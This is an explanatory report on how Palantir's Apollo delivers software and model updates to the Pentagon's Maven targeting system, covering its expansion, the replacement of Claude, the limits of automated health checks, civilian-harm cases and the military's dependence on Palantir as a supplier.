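In its 2020 S-1, Palantir wrote that AI models deployed at the edge, on computers close to the fighting, could be upgraded in real time. This is plausible for a vehicle with a working data link, because Apollo can send it a new release as soon as one is ready. A vehicle without a link has to wait until it reconnects or somebody brings the files.

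AIP, which Palantir launched in April 2023, added large language models, which can summarise reports and draft plans. These models are usually far bigger than the ones that pick out vehicles in drone footage, so they are harder to move.

### Code, settings and models

An update to a system like Maven can change its application code, its configuration or the weights of its AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds to an image or a question.

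| What changes | Example | How a fault might show |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | A new version of the map display | The program crashes or slows down |
| Configuration | The setting for which language model an application uses | Requests fail, or answers change in style and quality |
| Model weights | A retrained model for spotting vehicles | The model gives wrong answers at normal speed |

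Apollo's documentation mostly concerns code and configuration. A model's weights can ship in the same bundles if somebody packages them as a container image, but their size becomes a problem. A language model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Cloud companies host many commercial models, and applications send requests to them over the network. Apollo doesn't have to deliver the weights of those models and may only have to change a setting.

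How much of this Apollo does for Maven must partly be inferred. Palantir says Apollo manages every instance of its products, so Apollo presumably delivers the Palantir software in Maven. But Maven also contains other companies' work. The Stack describes Palantir as the main supplier of Maven's user interface and workflow software, and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, lists technology from Amazon, Microsoft, ECS Federal and L3Harris. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that several contractors helped train the object-detection algorithms, in an effort the Pentagon led at first. It is less clear whether new versions of those algorithms reach users through Apollo.

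### Maven's growth from five commands to all of them

In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract for Maven. Until then, a limited number of operators had used a prototype. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, reported that the contract extended access to thousands of users at five combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport). Palantir also agreed to integrate other firms' AI, and one of its executives said the company wanted to be able to add any new sensor or AI tool that became available.

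The Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to more than $1 billion in 2025. By March 2026 every combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a stable place in the defence budget.

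The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, sped up the rollout. A senior Pentagon official said at a conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, and that the Pentagon was extending it to all the commands and the National Guard Bureau (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licensing on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Poland signed a contract for Maven in November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*).

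Apollo's workload depends little on the number of users. Adding fifty thousand accounts to an existing cloud installation requires no new deployments, but each new isolated site needs its own hub, transfers and approvals. If Poland runs Maven on its own networks, its contract could therefore create more delivery work than a much larger number of new American users.

These figures also don't show how often Maven's software changes. At the conference, Pentagon officials gave numbers for users and targets (13,000 struck in 38 days) and said they were "pushing out" algorithms, but didn't say how often. Palantir's upgrade counts combine all its customers. The public figures therefore show that Maven spread quickly, but they don't confirm that its classified users received updates at a similar pace.

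### TITAN and the tactical edge

TITAN, the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, is an Army ground station that turns data from satellites, aircraft and ground sensors into targeting information. Delivering software to the stations is harder than delivering it to a headquarters, because they move with their units. In September 2026 the Army placed $192 million in production orders, $127 million with Palantir and $65 million with Anduril. *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (Smith, 2026) reported that the companies would deliver eight stations over 18 months. Four are advanced models with more processing power, and four are basic models built for mobility.

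The Army is also keeping nine prototypes in use, which Palantir will continue to maintain. That makes 17 stations of at least two designs, and units ran the prototypes in several configurations over four years. Apollo is designed to track such differences, and PFCS Forward could reduce the approval work at each station. But Smith doesn't mention Apollo, so the evidence for its use in TITAN is also Palantir's general statement about its products.

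Palantir's Maven Edge agent has also been part of a live-fire exercise. An exercise can show that software works in the field that day, but not that it can be kept up to date over months of poor connections.

### Replacing Claude

In November 2024 Palantir, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services announced that Anthropic's Claude models would be available to defence and intelligence users in Palantir's IL6 environment. Claude became part of Maven, where it helped sort and analyse intelligence.

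Anthropic wanted contract terms that would bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes", and in February 2026 it labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then had to remove Claude from its classified systems. Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later said the military's mistake had been to rely on a single model, whichever company made it.

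Pirate Wires links the dispute to an earlier update that crippled AI systems at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which it says increased the administration's fears about who controls the technology.

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

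The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to stop by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was in several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean account of the BBC's report. This fits Michael's version if the systems that missed the deadline were outside Maven. A federal appeals court had upheld the supply-chain designation on 25 September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times, 2026).

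Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that the Pentagon now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users who build applications choose which model to use.

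The full replacement took about seven months. Apollo could change the model-selection setting in minutes, so delivery probably did not cause the delay. Before that change, the new model has to be running on the same classified network and be approved to handle the data. Engineers then have to check each application that used the old model, since instructions written for Claude may produce different results with GPT or Grok.

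It is hard to judge how well the replacements work. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. Users can judge speed and convenience, but they may not notice when a fluent summary leaves out an important report. Sankar's claim that there was no operational impact also comes from the company that sells the system.

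### Models that agencies retrain themselves

An agency can keep its own copy of an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw or change that copy. Nvidia's Nemotron is one of the models Sankar named. Since June 2026, agencies have been able to obtain Nemotron models that they can retrain on isolated systems, using data that can never leave those systems.

Retraining complicates later updates. If an agency trains a Nemotron model on its own classified reports, the new weights exist only on the network where it was trained, and they may be classified themselves because models can reproduce parts of their training data. When Nvidia releases a better version, a bundle can bring it in, but it won't include the agency's additional training. The agency must then train and test again or keep its older model.

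Similarly, if Nvidia found a fault in the original weights, a recall of that release might not cover the agency's retrained copy unless the agency had recorded where the copy came from.

Retraining also takes computing power, which the military is short of. At the conference Harper covered, a Pentagon official said the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned data centres, along with computers in containers for use at the edge.

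### What a health check misses

Apollo's documented checks detect errors and poor performance, such as a service that crashes or responds slowly. A canary release works well for these faults. But a model that mistakes a lorry for a missile launcher can pass the same checks, because it still returns its answer on time and in the right format.

In an invented example, a drone films 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. The current model finds 90 launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other vehicles, which produces 99 false alarms. An updated model finds 95 launchers but wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles, which produces 198. The developers could truthfully advertise that the update finds more launchers, and it would pass every health check, but the share of alerts that are wrong would rise from 52% to 68%.

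Developers could check for this by requiring a new model to score well on images labelled by people before it moves to the next channel. Apollo would hold back any model that failed. Suitable images are hard to get. A model that does well on desert footage may do badly in a city or in snow, and an enemy can change its camouflage after the test. On an isolated network, people who find mistakes may also be unable to send examples back to the developers.

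A correct detection can still lead to a wrong decision. Shabibi writes that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's AI detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers going home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor's account is right, the error was about who was in the vehicle, and the detection would still have counted as a success in a test of how well the model spots vehicles.

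Shabibi also examined Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's AI in December 2017. He found that civilian harm increased and saw no evidence that the AI had reduced it. But the findings can't show that the AI caused the increase, because information about which strikes used Maven is still classified and President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier in 2017. They are also weak evidence about the software in use in 2026, because they concern early detection algorithms.

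The most serious recent case is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that the department has not released. Investigators blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a summary by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision.

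These accounts show a limit on what updates can achieve, though none of them blames a faulty update. A site can run the newest software and model with an old record of what a building is used for. Apollo tracks software versions, but someone else has to keep the intelligence current.

### Fast updates or slower testing

The argument for fast updates is that outdated software can also kill people. A model trained on last year's vehicles may not recognize newer decoys, and a known error keeps affecting decisions until the fix arrives. The former intelligence officer who believed faulty software had caused civilian deaths was complaining about fixes stuck in the approval process. Michael made a similar argument about language models, saying that the leading company changes "every month" and that troops shouldn't have to rely on one that has fallen behind.

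But a fault now spreads further. The Pentagon's AI chief said in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Users who could once have noticed that two systems disagreed may now have only one to look at.

People also have less time to catch a model's mistakes. Sankar said that 50 people once needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that cuts the labour a thousandfold, but it leaves about 14 seconds per strike if that person checks every one. Other people may review the targets before or after, and Sankar said AI does not pick them. But at that pace a planner could hardly notice that a new model raises more false alarms than the old one.

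The two cases are easier to reconcile if code and models follow different schedules. A security fix to the map display can reasonably go out the same day. A new detection model could wait in an earlier release channel until people had compared its detections with the old model's on recent footage. Apollo's channels and constraints already allow this, so the Pentagon and its suppliers can decide whether to do it. They would need an exception for models with a known dangerous fault, because going back to the previous version may be safer than waiting for a new one.

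### Dependence on Palantir

The Pentagon can now choose among several companies' language models, but in Maven it still reaches them through Palantir's software. According to the contract database HigherGov, the Army ordered $3.2 million of Maven work without competition in January 2026, on the grounds that only one company could supply it. In 2025 the Army had merged 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) described this as an apparent attempt to simplify purchasing and cut costs.

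In a one-page memo headed "Funding Palantir", signed on 4 August 2026, Feinberg told officials to fund up to $243.9 million of the company's services by 31 March 2027 and to look for more money through 2028. He wrote that Palantir was helping the department understand delays in making and maintaining munitions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026) reported that the memo did not specify which products the money was for, so it may be unrelated to Maven or Apollo. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes a separate $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, about three times the total value of the five-year contract of 2024.

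US law requires officials to justify in writing any contract they award without competition. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) notes that Feinberg's memo gave no such justification. An analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the memo might only be a request for ideas, but that its omission of the rule suggested officials either did not know of it or saw no need to restate it. A Pentagon official called the memo "standard practice" and said the department sends similar ones about other companies, but gave no examples. Palantir did not comment. About half of the $3.2 billion in federal contract commitments the company has received since 2024 came without competition, according to The Next Web's *A Pentagon memo tells staff to spend $244m with Palantir*.

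Palantir has itself argued for competition where it is the outsider. In a protest over a Defense Intelligence Agency contract, it argued that the agency was wasting money and breaking the law by refusing to consider commercial software, according to Axios' *Palantir fights Pentagon over key intelligence contract* (2026). Palantir says that buying a finished product costs taxpayers less than building a new one. That is a reason to let Palantir bid, but not a reason to buy from it without asking for other bids.

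Replacing Palantir would probably be much harder than replacing Claude. The Pentagon could change models while Maven's screens, data connections and delivery system stayed in place. A new supplier would have to rebuild those connections, retrain more than 100,000 users and obtain new approvals at each site. Programs packaged in standard containers could move to another delivery system fairly easily, but Apollo's rules for what each site may install, and in what order, would need translating and testing before anyone could safely switch Apollo off.
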